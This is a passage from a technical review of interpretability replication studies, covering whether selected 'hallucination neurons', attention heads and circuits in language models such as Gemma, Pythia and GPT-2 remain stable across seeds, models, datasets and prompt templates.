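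Zou and Hastie's remedy is the elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties. They prove that, for two standardised inputs whose weights have the same sign, the difference between the weights is at most proportional to √(2(1 − r))/λ₂, where r is the correlation between the inputs and λ₂ is the strength of the L2 penalty. As r approaches 1, the difference must shrink to zero, so similar inputs tend to enter or leave the model together.

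Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics for this and related problems, intended as a minimum standard for claims based on a few neurons. Three of them examine the selection within one dataset:

- **Correlation** measures how many of the chosen neurons have a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, with a neuron that was left out. More than about 30% is a warning sign.
- **Bootstrap stability** repeats the search at least five times on training sets redrawn at random from the original examples. An average Jaccard overlap below 0.7 is a warning sign.
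- **L1 and L2 agreement** trains a second classifier with an L2 penalty and takes the same number of top-ranked neurons. If these include less than half of the original selection, that is a warning sign.

Gemma 3 4B triggered all three warnings on every dataset:

| Dataset | Neurons with a strongly correlated outsider | Bootstrap overlap | Agreement with L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
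| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were strongly correlated with at least one neuron that was not selected. An overlap of 0.47 between two lists of ten means they share about six neurons. The selection is far from random, but a researcher who named the ten neurons from a single run would probably have named several different ones if the data had been redrawn.

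The diagnostics also have limits. A correlation of 0.7 means that two neurons share only about half their variance, so one may be a poor substitute for the other. It would also help to know how many randomly chosen neurons have an equally close partner. The three tests are not independent, because correlation among neurons is a likely cause of the other two problems. Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as practical guidelines. For future work, they propose a more direct test, which is to intervene on the correlated neurons outside the selected set and see whether they work equally well.

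Another diagnostic compares the neurons chosen on different datasets and models. An overlap at or near zero counts as a warning. The trivia and biomedical searches shared four neurons, the trivia and NQ-Open searches shared one, and the biomedical and NQ-Open searches shared none. Yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical questions, so two sets with no neurons in common can evidently carry much of the same information.

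Gemma's trivia set and MedGemma's biomedical set had three neurons in common, an overlap of 0.231. One of them, neuron 4,146 in layer 16, was also in Gemma's biomedical set. It is a reasonable candidate for further tests. However, both models derive from the same earlier model, so the overlap shows that some neurons are still selected after further training, but not what would happen in a separately trained model.

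Vaddi and Vaddi also tested stability by retraining each classifier with five random seeds. The average overlap was 0.467, almost the same as the bootstrap result for TriviaQA. They call this moderate agreement and take it as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal, but under Cavus and colleagues' threshold it would be a warning sign. Both interpretations can be right, as with the overlap in the first section.

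The results also depend on the strength of the penalty. According to *Week 2*, a progress report on Nguyen's replication, weakening the penalty to a third of its original strength raised the number of neurons from 38 to 219 and accuracy by four percentage points to 80.5%. The neuron with the largest weight in the original set fell to fifth place, and it dropped out when the penalty was more than three times as strong as the original. On its own, this neuron had an AUROC of only 0.590, while another in the model reached 0.703.

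Even with the same penalty setting, the number of neurons selected can vary widely. Nguyen found 38 neurons on TriviaQA with Gemma 3 4B, while Cavus and colleagues found nine in one run and ten in another. One likely reason is the amount of training data. The prediction error is summed over all the examples, so a larger training set makes the penalty weaker relative to the error, and more neurons are selected.

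Two other studies compared selected neurons with random ones in sets of increasing size. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucination, selected neurons did better mainly in sets of fewer than about 50. By about 300, random neurons worked equally well. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) also found random neurons competitive in larger sets. Selection therefore makes a small detector more efficient, but the information it uses is spread across much of the network.

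### Does changing the neurons change the answers?

Nguyen's replication added a random-neuron comparison, which the original scaling experiments lacked. On FaithEval, a test in which a passage contradicts established facts, Gemma followed the passage 64.2% of the time with the 38 H-neurons switched off and 70.5% with their activations tripled. When eight random sets of the same size were scaled instead, the rate stayed at about 66% throughout. On questions with false premises, the same change in the H-neurons raised acceptance of the premises by 4.8 percentage points, while three random sets had no clear effect.

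This is the best evidence that the neurons influence behaviour, but the influence is limited. On FaithEval, 862 of the 1,000 answers kept the same compliance label at every setting. *Week 2* also notes that the project had not checked whether tripling the activations damaged the model's general abilities.

The original result on harmful requests looks less secure. Gao and colleagues truncated responses at 256 tokens, and Nguyen noticed that Gemma often began with a long disclaimer before giving harmful advice. Switching the neurons off made the disclaimers longer, so truncation hid more of the harmful content. With the 256-token limit, going from zero to triple activation appeared to raise harmful compliance by 6.2 points. With a 5,000-token limit, the increase was 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 7.2). The later *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* reports that, under a more detailed grading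 scheme, harmful answers became more severe but not clearly more numerous.

Cavus and colleagues measured accuracy instead of compliance. Their remaining diagnostic compares an intervention on the chosen neurons with the same intervention on random neurons from the same layers. Accuracy was as follows:

| Model and dataset | No intervention | Chosen neurons suppressed | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
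| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

They report that suppressing the chosen neurons had a significant effect on both models, beyond that of suppressing random neurons. But the significance test compares suppressing the chosen neurons with no intervention, not with suppressing random ones. In Gemma, accuracy fell by 2.4 points when the chosen neurons were suppressed and by 1.4 points when random neurons were, a difference of one point. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points in the opposite direction, twice as much as suppressing the chosen neurons did. These results are weak evidence that the chosen neurons have a special causal role.

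Suppressing the neurons made the model less accurate, which is the opposite of what should happen if they caused false answers. The method may be partly responsible. Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, including any whose activity predicts a correct answer, and unlike Gao and colleagues, they did not choose the penalty to protect the model's performance.

Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the neurons' activations in three models, using 200 new questions per domain, and found no effect on accuracy. Setting the activations to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling them also made almost no difference. This is compatible with the compliance results, since a model can become more willing to follow a misleading passage without getting more trivia questions wrong. But it does suggest that "hallucination neurons" is a poor name for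 what the interventions control.

Chen, Quan and colleagues had more success improving accuracy in their study of citations. They used an elastic net to find neurons and kept those it selected consistently. Suppressing those neurons made the references more accurate, while suppressing random neurons did not. The neurons were specific to individual fields of the reference, so the result supports a narrower claim than one about a general tendency to hallucinate.

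### Which grades of claim survived?

| Retest | Detection | Causal influence | Unique localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, one model | Survived on new trivia questions | Survived for misleading passages and false premises; uncertain for harmful requests | Not supported, because the set changed with the penalty |
| Cavus and colleagues, two related models | Survived, though weakly on NQ-Open | Not clearly stronger than random neurons | Not supported by the correlation, stability or ranking tests |
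| Vaddi and Vaddi, five models | Survived within five of six domains, but mostly failed across them | No measurable effect on accuracy | Not supported, with an overlap of 0.467 between seeds |

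## Do the same neurons or components turn up in other models?

Gao and colleagues' search for hallucination neurons produced a working detector in all six models they tried, but that does not mean the models share any neurons. Neurons and other components have no common numbering across separately trained models, so researchers have to match them by what they do. By that test, very few neurons have a close counterpart even in a model that differs only in its random seed. The number of components that a behaviour depends on can also change a lot between models. The function of a group of components and its rough depth in the network carry over more often, as does the success of a search procedure.

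### A new random seed

The smallest change to a model is retraining it from different initial weights. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five such versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated with it most strongly.

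With tens of thousands of candidates, some fairly high correlations are bound to turn up. Two models might also hold the same information without dividing it among neurons in the same way. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the comparison after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them. Each neuron's score is the difference between the two results, averaged over the other versions:

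excess correlation = correlation with the best-matching neuron − correlation with the best-matching mixture

A neuron whose best matches average 0.75 and whose best-matching mixtures average 0.20 scores 0.55, the difference between the two. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, a cut-off they admit has no principled basis. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal by this definition. The share was 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family.

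Most universal neurons have a clear interpretation. Some respond to a particular letter, a comma in the previous token, the position in the text or medical writing. Others mainly affect the output. One lowers the probability of years between 1700 and 2050, and a few change the model's confidence in the next token or effectively switch off an attention head. Universal neurons also tend to be inactive on most text and occasionally activate strongly, as a neuron that responds to one thing would. These neurons do basic text processing, which is very different from behaviours such as refusing a request.

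Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five versions of GPT-2 small through training, using 5 million tokens of text. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at the three-quarter point. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and more than 90% were in the last two layers. Most of these neurons must therefore form in the first quarter of training, which the study did not cover. The share depends much more on the cut-off for counting a neuron as universal than on the checkpoint. At the last checkpoint, 11.33% of neurons passed a cut-off of 0.4, but only 2.41% passed 0.6.

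Zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons had very little effect. If so, GPT-2 small would work almost as well without 94% of its MLP neurons, which is difficult to believe. Comparing equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons from the same layers would be more informative.

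These figures suggest that a claim about an arbitrary neuron is unlikely to hold in another version of the model. If ten neurons each have a 1.3% chance of a close match in another version, there is an 88% chance that none has one. At 4.2%, the chance is still 65%. Neurons selected for their effect on the output may have better odds, since universal neurons seem to have more influence than average. The test is also strict because it only compares individual neurons. If a second model splits one neuron's job between two neurons, neither may count as a match, even though the model does the same job.

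Gurnee and colleagues compared models trained from different random seeds because they expected larger changes, such as a new architecture, to make the neurons even less similar. Until someone finds matching neurons in other models, a claim about particular neurons is best read as applying only to the trained model studied.

### Attention heads and depth

Attention heads are larger and far less numerous than neurons, so they might be more stable. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested this on 26 small architectures. They trained each one 50 times from different seeds, or five times if it was the size of GPT-2 small. They then scored each head by how closely its attention patterns on 100 prompts matched those of the most similar head in the same layer of the other versions, where 1 means identical.

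Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in deeper models.

Unlike the neuron study, this one did not subtract a baseline for chance similarity. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within a single model resemble one another more in the early and late layers than in the middle. A head in an early or late layer could easily resemble a head in another version of the model, even if the two do different jobs. This general resemblance may explain part of the contrast between layers.

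In the deeper models, adding weight decay, which keeps weights small, made heads more consistent between seeds and barely changed how well the models predicted text. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, although the researchers had to use a different similarity measure for it. Two models may therefore build similar residual streams from different contributions by individual components.

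The depth of components carried over fairly well between models. When Bali and colleagues allowed a head to match heads in any layer, most best matches still came from the same layer, although matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out. Across architectures, heads with similar activation patterns tended to be at a similar relative depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that the best matches for neurons were also usually at a similar depth. A description such as "about halfway through the network" is therefore more likely to hold in another model than "layer 16, neuron 4,146".

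### The same algorithm with different heads

A circuit's components can also change within a single training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training.

In the most thoroughly studied task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The circuit has three steps:

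1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Others use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. A last group copies "Mary" to the output or lowers the score of "John".

Individual heads gained these functions and later lost them. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 started copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which helped the model continue sequences such as numbers and days, lost that function late in training, just as a head six layers later gained it. The model's performance on the tasks remained steady.

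To test whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers identified the heads for each step again at each checkpoint and measured how much of the relevant ablation effect they accounted for. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, with no sudden shifts in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This test is slightly circular, because the researchers were looking for heads that fitted the known steps. But those heads would probably not have accounted for so much of the effect if the algorithm had changed.

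Pythia-160M did not use one type of attention head that the larger models used to detect repeated words. Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible solutions. All their models came from one family and were trained on the same data.

The later results on seeds fit their conclusion, since Bali and colleagues also found the residual stream more stable than the heads that write to it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the 2024 finding as consistency in high-level mechanisms rather than in specific parts. They add that most circuit studies still examine one model, often at one checkpoint.

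### How many heads does it take?

Two models can perform the same function with very different degrees of specialization. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* retested a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues, which used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google", and the original study found that a few attention heads largely determine which it does.

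The original study said that the model completes its prompts correctly when the false statement is absent, but GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of 10,000. The retest therefore used new sets of prompts, and the main findings held in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

The result in Llama 3.1 8B was much weaker. The same method found one head that strongly favoured copying, while support for the true answer was spread over several heads. Disabling the copying head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama 3.1 8B is about the same size as Pythia 6.9B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

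Either the computation is spread over more heads in Llama, or the method the researchers used to rank heads missed the important ones. They used the logit lens, which translates each component's contribution directly into scores for output words, and they note that it may be unreliable in some larger models.

Newer evidence favours the first explanation. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied similar copying in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", the model becomes more likely to complete "The capital of China is" with "Tokyo". Zheng and Shi learned an on/off switch for every head at once and ranked the heads by the result. They then scored how far zeroing the top heads restored the model's preference for the right answer, with 1 meaning that it fully undid the effect of the distracting sentence.

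The score was 0.21 with the top 20 of 1,024 heads zeroed, 0.72 with the top 40 and 1.46 with the top 80. Zeroing 80 random heads made the problem slightly worse. So it took dozens of heads to remove the copying, at least with this ranking. This test is not exactly comparable to the earlier retest, because the distracting sentence here is true and is about a different subject.

Zheng and Shi's main aim was to find out whether the same heads cause copying across 19 relations, such as capitals, colours and tools, which they grouped into four families. They searched for heads on one relation, on one family and on all the relations together, then repeated the analysis in two other models:

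| Model | Heads shared by the all-relations set and a family set, out of 80 | Expected by chance | Effect on other relations in the same family | Effect on the same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3 | 6.3 | 1.14 | 1.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.8 | 6.3 | 1.24 | 1.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3 | 8.2 | 1.23 | 1.61 |

The last two columns show how well heads found on one relation worked elsewhere, with their effect on unrelated families set to 1. In all three models, a shared core of heads accounts for much of the effect, and other heads are more specific to a relation.

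Zheng and Shi also stress that 75 of Llama's 80 all-relations heads appeared in at least one single-relation search. But about 63 of the 80 would have appeared if each of the 19 searches had picked 80 of the 1,024 heads at random. The overlaps in the table are stronger evidence. They show that the three models organise this behaviour in a similar way, but not that any head in one model corresponds to a head in another.

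### Searches borrowed from neuroscience

Some searches work in almost every model. Neuroscientists locate the brain's language regions by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this comparison to 18 language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They selected the units that responded most strongly to sentences relative to made-up words. These units were single numbers in the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons.

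The researchers found language-selective units in all 18 models and tested ablation in ten. Zeroing 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks, with a standardised effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. When they zeroed 1%, the models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox", and Mistral-7B mostly repeated the word "fool".

Other abilities gave less consistent results. The researchers looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic problems. Removing these units caused the expected greater loss on harder maths questions in only three of ten models. For social reasoning, they compared stories about people's false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and the resulting units passed the test in four of ten models. The social search used only ten stories of each kind, and each ability had only one benchmark. Some of the failures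 may therefore reflect a weak search rather than a lack of specialised units.

Even the language result shows only that the units are necessary for language, not that they do nothing else. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand any question, so it fails at every task posed in words. The random units used for comparison also matched the language units only in number. If the language units tended to have larger activations, removing them would do more damage for that reason alone.

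In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used a similar search for 67 grammatical patterns in seven models. For each pattern, they compared 1,000 grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions and selected the 1% of residual-stream units whose activations differed most.

The researchers searched each half of the sentences separately, and the two searches shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the pattern (Jaccard overlaps of 0.46 to 0.91). When they assigned the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" at random, the two searches shared only 1%, about what would be expected by chance.

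Ablating the units lowered accuracy on new sentences by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.9 in Gemma-3-4B, with 12.7 in Mistral-7B. Patterns with more consistent units did not show significantly larger ablation effects. A search can therefore find nearly the same units each time even if the model does not depend on them.

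One aspect of the organisation did recur, in that different rules for agreement between words, as in "this book" and "these books", shared many more units with one another than with unrelated rules. Rules for agreement between nouns and words like "this" had an average overlap of 69% with one another and 10% with rules in other categories.

### A matching curve with a different cause

A retest can reproduce the overall pattern of a result without reproducing the mechanism behind it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers worked with features, which are patterns that a second network learns to extract from a model's activations. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing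 them and injecting a feature for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers intervened at that line break.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the intervention on four open models, in seven combinations of model, feature set and rhyme. In every combination it again worked at only one position, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, where the model was about to produce the rhyming word, rather than at the line break. Random features also had their largest effect near the end, though a much smaller one. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

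These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the model little to plan, so Jacopin ended the prompt at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the intervention did not redirect the rhyme at the end.

In a final test that did not use features, Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth. He copied the residual stream at the line break from one poem into the other, at every layer. If the line break held a plan for the rhyme, the rhyme of the fourth line should have changed. It switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test was large enough to detect a switch in about 1.4% of lines.

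These results don't refute the original finding. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is between a hundred and a thousand times larger than these models, and he could run the last test on only one of them. He also cites Hanna and Ameisen (2026), who found rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and reported that planning emerges with scale. But his results show how easily a retest can look successful. An earlier paper of his called the same kind of single-peaked curve a replication, although the curve peaked at the final token.

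## Do the same neurons or components matter when the prompt changes?

Within one model, each neuron and attention head keeps the same index across prompts, so researchers can check directly whether the same ones matter when the prompt changes. The attention heads and MLP blocks that matter on one prompt mostly matter on others too, but removing them harms unrelated tasks about as much as the task being studied. Neurons are more specific to a task, but few of the same ones matter from prompt to prompt, even when the prompts share a format. Changing the format can produce a very different circuit, although two circuits that share few components may still do the same job.

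### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the "John gave a drink to" task from the previous section, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard.

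They paired each of 1,000 examples per task with an altered version that had a different right answer, then estimated how much patching each part of the model between the two versions would affect the answer. The 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects formed that example's circuit, and the parts that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 circuits formed the task set. They did this once with components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and once with neurons.

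The first measure is how much of an example's circuit the task set covers:

reuse = average over examples of (parts in both the example's circuit and the task set / parts in the example's circuit)

If an example's circuit has 24 parts and 21 of them are in the task set, its reuse is 21/24, or 87.5%.

The second measure is necessity, from which Li and Subramani subtracted the damage done by removing random parts of the same number and type:

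necessity = (accuracy without the random parts − accuracy without the task set) / accuracy of the intact model

A model that scores 90% intact, 80% without the random parts and 35% without the task set has a necessity of 45/90, or 0.5.

The third is the specificity gap, which compares different task sets by their effect on one task:

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task without its own set − average accuracy lost on that task without each of the other tasks' sets

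If removing the addition set lowers a model's addition score by 60 points, and removing another task's set lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points. A gap of zero means removing another task's set lowers the score as much on average.

### Components recur but neurons are more specific

Li and Subramani scored the parts with two methods: EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients between the two versions of a prompt, and RelP, which uses a single backward pass with modified gradient rules. They measured necessity and specificity by zeroing the parts on 200 new examples per task.

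| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Comparisons with other tasks weaken the component sets' apparent replication across examples. With EAP-IG, removing another task's set hurt performance almost exactly as much as removing the task's own. The results were similar when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of with zero.

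The composition of the sets helps explain this. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 components. For addition, 23.7 of those were MLP blocks on average. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 must share at least 22, so high reuse was nearly guaranteed. Removing such a set leaves the model with almost no MLP blocks, so it will struggle with any task. Too few blocks remain outside the set for a fully matched random comparison, which also makes the set's necessity score hard to interpret.

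The Llama and Qwen models have more attention heads to choose from, and their task sets overlapped less, but their specificity gaps were still close to zero with both methods. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads were in all six task sets. One of the three heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests it does a general job rather than a step in any one task.

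Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the components in the addition set that were not also in another task's set, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the other tasks, removing the unshared components lowered accuracy on different tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

The pattern was the opposite for neurons. A task's own set did far more harm than the others, but it covered only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. The low coverage may be partly due to the circuits' size. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is about 24,000 neurons, and many near the cut-off probably have tiny effects and arbitrary ranks. But reuse was also much lower for neurons than for components when the researchers kept only the top 1%.

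The neuron sets were also large, averaging 2,242 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, far more than the handful in many localization claims. In that model, addition and the three multiple-choice tasks lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy when another task's neurons were removed, and at least 55% when their own were removed.

Consistency therefore trades off against specificity. A claim about an MLP block will probably hold on new examples of a task, but this is weak evidence that the model does the task in that block, because the block might matter just as much for science questions. A claim about neurons is more specific to the task, but the neurons that matter are mostly different from one example to the next. A replication that tests only new examples of the same task cannot detect whether a component matters just as much for other tasks.

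Using features, like those in the rhyming experiments, did not remove the trade-off. Li and Subramani tested them in Gemma 2 2B and found average reuse of 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. Features were about as specific as neurons. The study covers small models and short answers, and larger models might have the capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

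The scoring method also mattered, and changing it altered the components more than changing the task did. For the same task and model, the EAP-IG and RelP sets had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Two EAP-IG component sets for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### Parts that reflect the wording of the task

Neurons or features that recur across prompts may reflect the prompts' shared wording rather than the computation of interest. In the "John gave a drink to" task, zeroing the neurons in the task set left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the examples also left accuracy unchanged. But when Li and Subramani zeroed each example's own top features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

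They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. The comparison is uneven, because each example's own feature set was at least four times as large as the shared set. Still, it shows that components can recur reliably without being necessary for the answer.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested the effect of changing the prompt template. They mainly studied subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The senators like to watch television shows and", after which the model should prefer a plural verb. Other templates put a second noun before the verb, as in "The teachers the parent", where the verb must agree with "parent".

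One study took 1,000 prompts from a mixture of templates and found a separate circuit, or set of connections between components, for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but those in different groups had almost no connections in common. Circuits also varied with the template in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks.

The split is not always this sharp. On two coding tasks, the average overlap between templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the model, whereas random circuits of the same size would overlap by about 0.03. When researchers compared 15,840 specifications of an analysis, the choice of prompt variant had only a small effect.

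### How an average can describe no template

Many studies score parts on a mixture of templates and keep those with the highest average scores. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that a task has two equally common templates, and that a part's score is the amount it adds to the model's preference for the right answer. Three parts work only on template A, three work only on template B, and three general parts contribute a little to both:

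| Parts | Score of each on template A | Score of each on template B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B1, B2, B3 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| G1, G2, G3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A researcher who keeps the top three parts gets A1 to A3 from template A alone, B1 to B3 from template B alone, and G1 to G3 from the average of the two. G1 to G3 are not in the top three for either template. On any prompt, all the parts together contribute 27 + 15 = 42. The averaged circuit preserves 15 of that, or 36%, while a circuit found on the prompt's own template would preserve 27, or 64%.

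Keeping all nine parts would preserve everything, but three of them would be idle on every prompt. The search would miss a part that adds 9 on one template and subtracts 9 on the other, because its scores average to zero despite its large effect on both.

Li and Subramani's rule of keeping parts found in half of the examples would fail differently, by leaving the task set empty. If three templates were equally common and each had its own top three parts, every part would appear in only a third of the circuits.

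Wu and colleagues argue that researchers may never find one circuit that covers a whole task, because a task can be worded in endless ways. In one case they describe, a circuit had the wrong effect on a new template. They measured the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the incorrect ones. On "The teachers the parent", this difference was 0.12 for the full model and 0.07 when only the circuit found for that prompt could respond to it. When only the circuit from the "senators" prompt could respond, the difference was −0.22, which means the model preferred the incorrect forms.

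The reverse swap worked much better. On the "senators" prompt, the circuit from "The teachers the parent" preserved 0.26 of the full model's 0.35. Nobody could have predicted from the circuits' overlap of 0.13 alone that one swap would mostly work and the other would fail. This is a single pair of prompts, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

A component that matters for several prompts may not do the same thing in all of them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the signals that cause attention heads to attend to particular tokens in the "John gave a drink to" task. The circuits clustered by prompt format, and heads received different signals in different clusters. GPT-2's circuit depended strongly on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's was more sensitive to smaller changes in wording. A set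 of rewordings that tests a claim well in one model may therefore miss the changes that matter in another.

### Can different circuits carry out the same computation?

The studies above mostly compare lists of parts or connections. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that such comparisons can suggest a difference in mechanism where there is none.

The researchers used a simple copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words and then the first five again, and it must produce the target. They kept this rule fixed and varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They ran the search three times for each condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits, again made up of edges.

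The circuits showed little sign of specialising by word frequency, although those found on rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so running the search again on new words from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands.

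The researchers then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits could do. They started with a core of edges found in all five conditions and added edges from one band's circuit that were outside this core. They compared how much this improved accuracy on that band and on the others:

transfer = average gain on the other bands / gain on the circuit's own band

In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the circuit's own word-frequency band and by 0.733 on the others, so transfer was 97%. Across the five models, transfer ranged from 81% to 97%. Edges that looked specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common ones.

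The edges found in all five conditions were not enough on their own, reaching only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. This fits a computation with several interchangeable connections, where the search keeps different ones on different runs. But removing any one of the circuits reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero, so they were not wholly separate alternatives.

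Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on the prompt's first token. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for recall. Circuits for copying and recall had an overlap of only 0.21, and transfer between them was about zero (−0.06). The method can therefore distinguish separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

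Another of their tests is less convincing. They copied the residual stream at the final token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the copied stream at least 94% of the time. But this worked best late in the network, at layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. The stream may already contain the answer by then, and if so, the test shows little about how the model reached it.

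Some circuits also transferred less well than the main result suggests. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits found on the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the smaller size of the circuits for common words. Even so, testing only common words would have produced a circuit that often failed on rare ones. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, transfer between bands was 94% to 99%, and the imbalance was reversed in four of the five models.

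### What this means for a replication

If Bayat Makou and colleagues are right, finding a different circuit on new prompts does not by itself show that a claim has failed to replicate. It counts against unique localization, because other edges would have worked equally well, but the original circuit might still work on the new prompts. Testing the original circuit, unchanged, on those prompts would show whether it does. Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

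Their result does not rule out real differences between templates. They changed how common the words were but not the structure of the prompt, which Wu and colleagues did change. The differences between templates also look too large to be noise from the search, since circuits found within one template were usually very similar. But Wu and colleagues do not report systematically testing circuits from one template on another, so it is unclear how often the different circuits do different things.

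Small changes in format can alter a circuit more than rewording the instruction does. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined models that grade text. Rewording the instruction changed the circuit's edges about as much as drawing a new sample of examples did. Renaming the prompt's field labels as well reduced edge overlap by another 10 to 25 percentage points. Component overlap stayed above 45% throughout, so many of the same components remained even when their connections changed.

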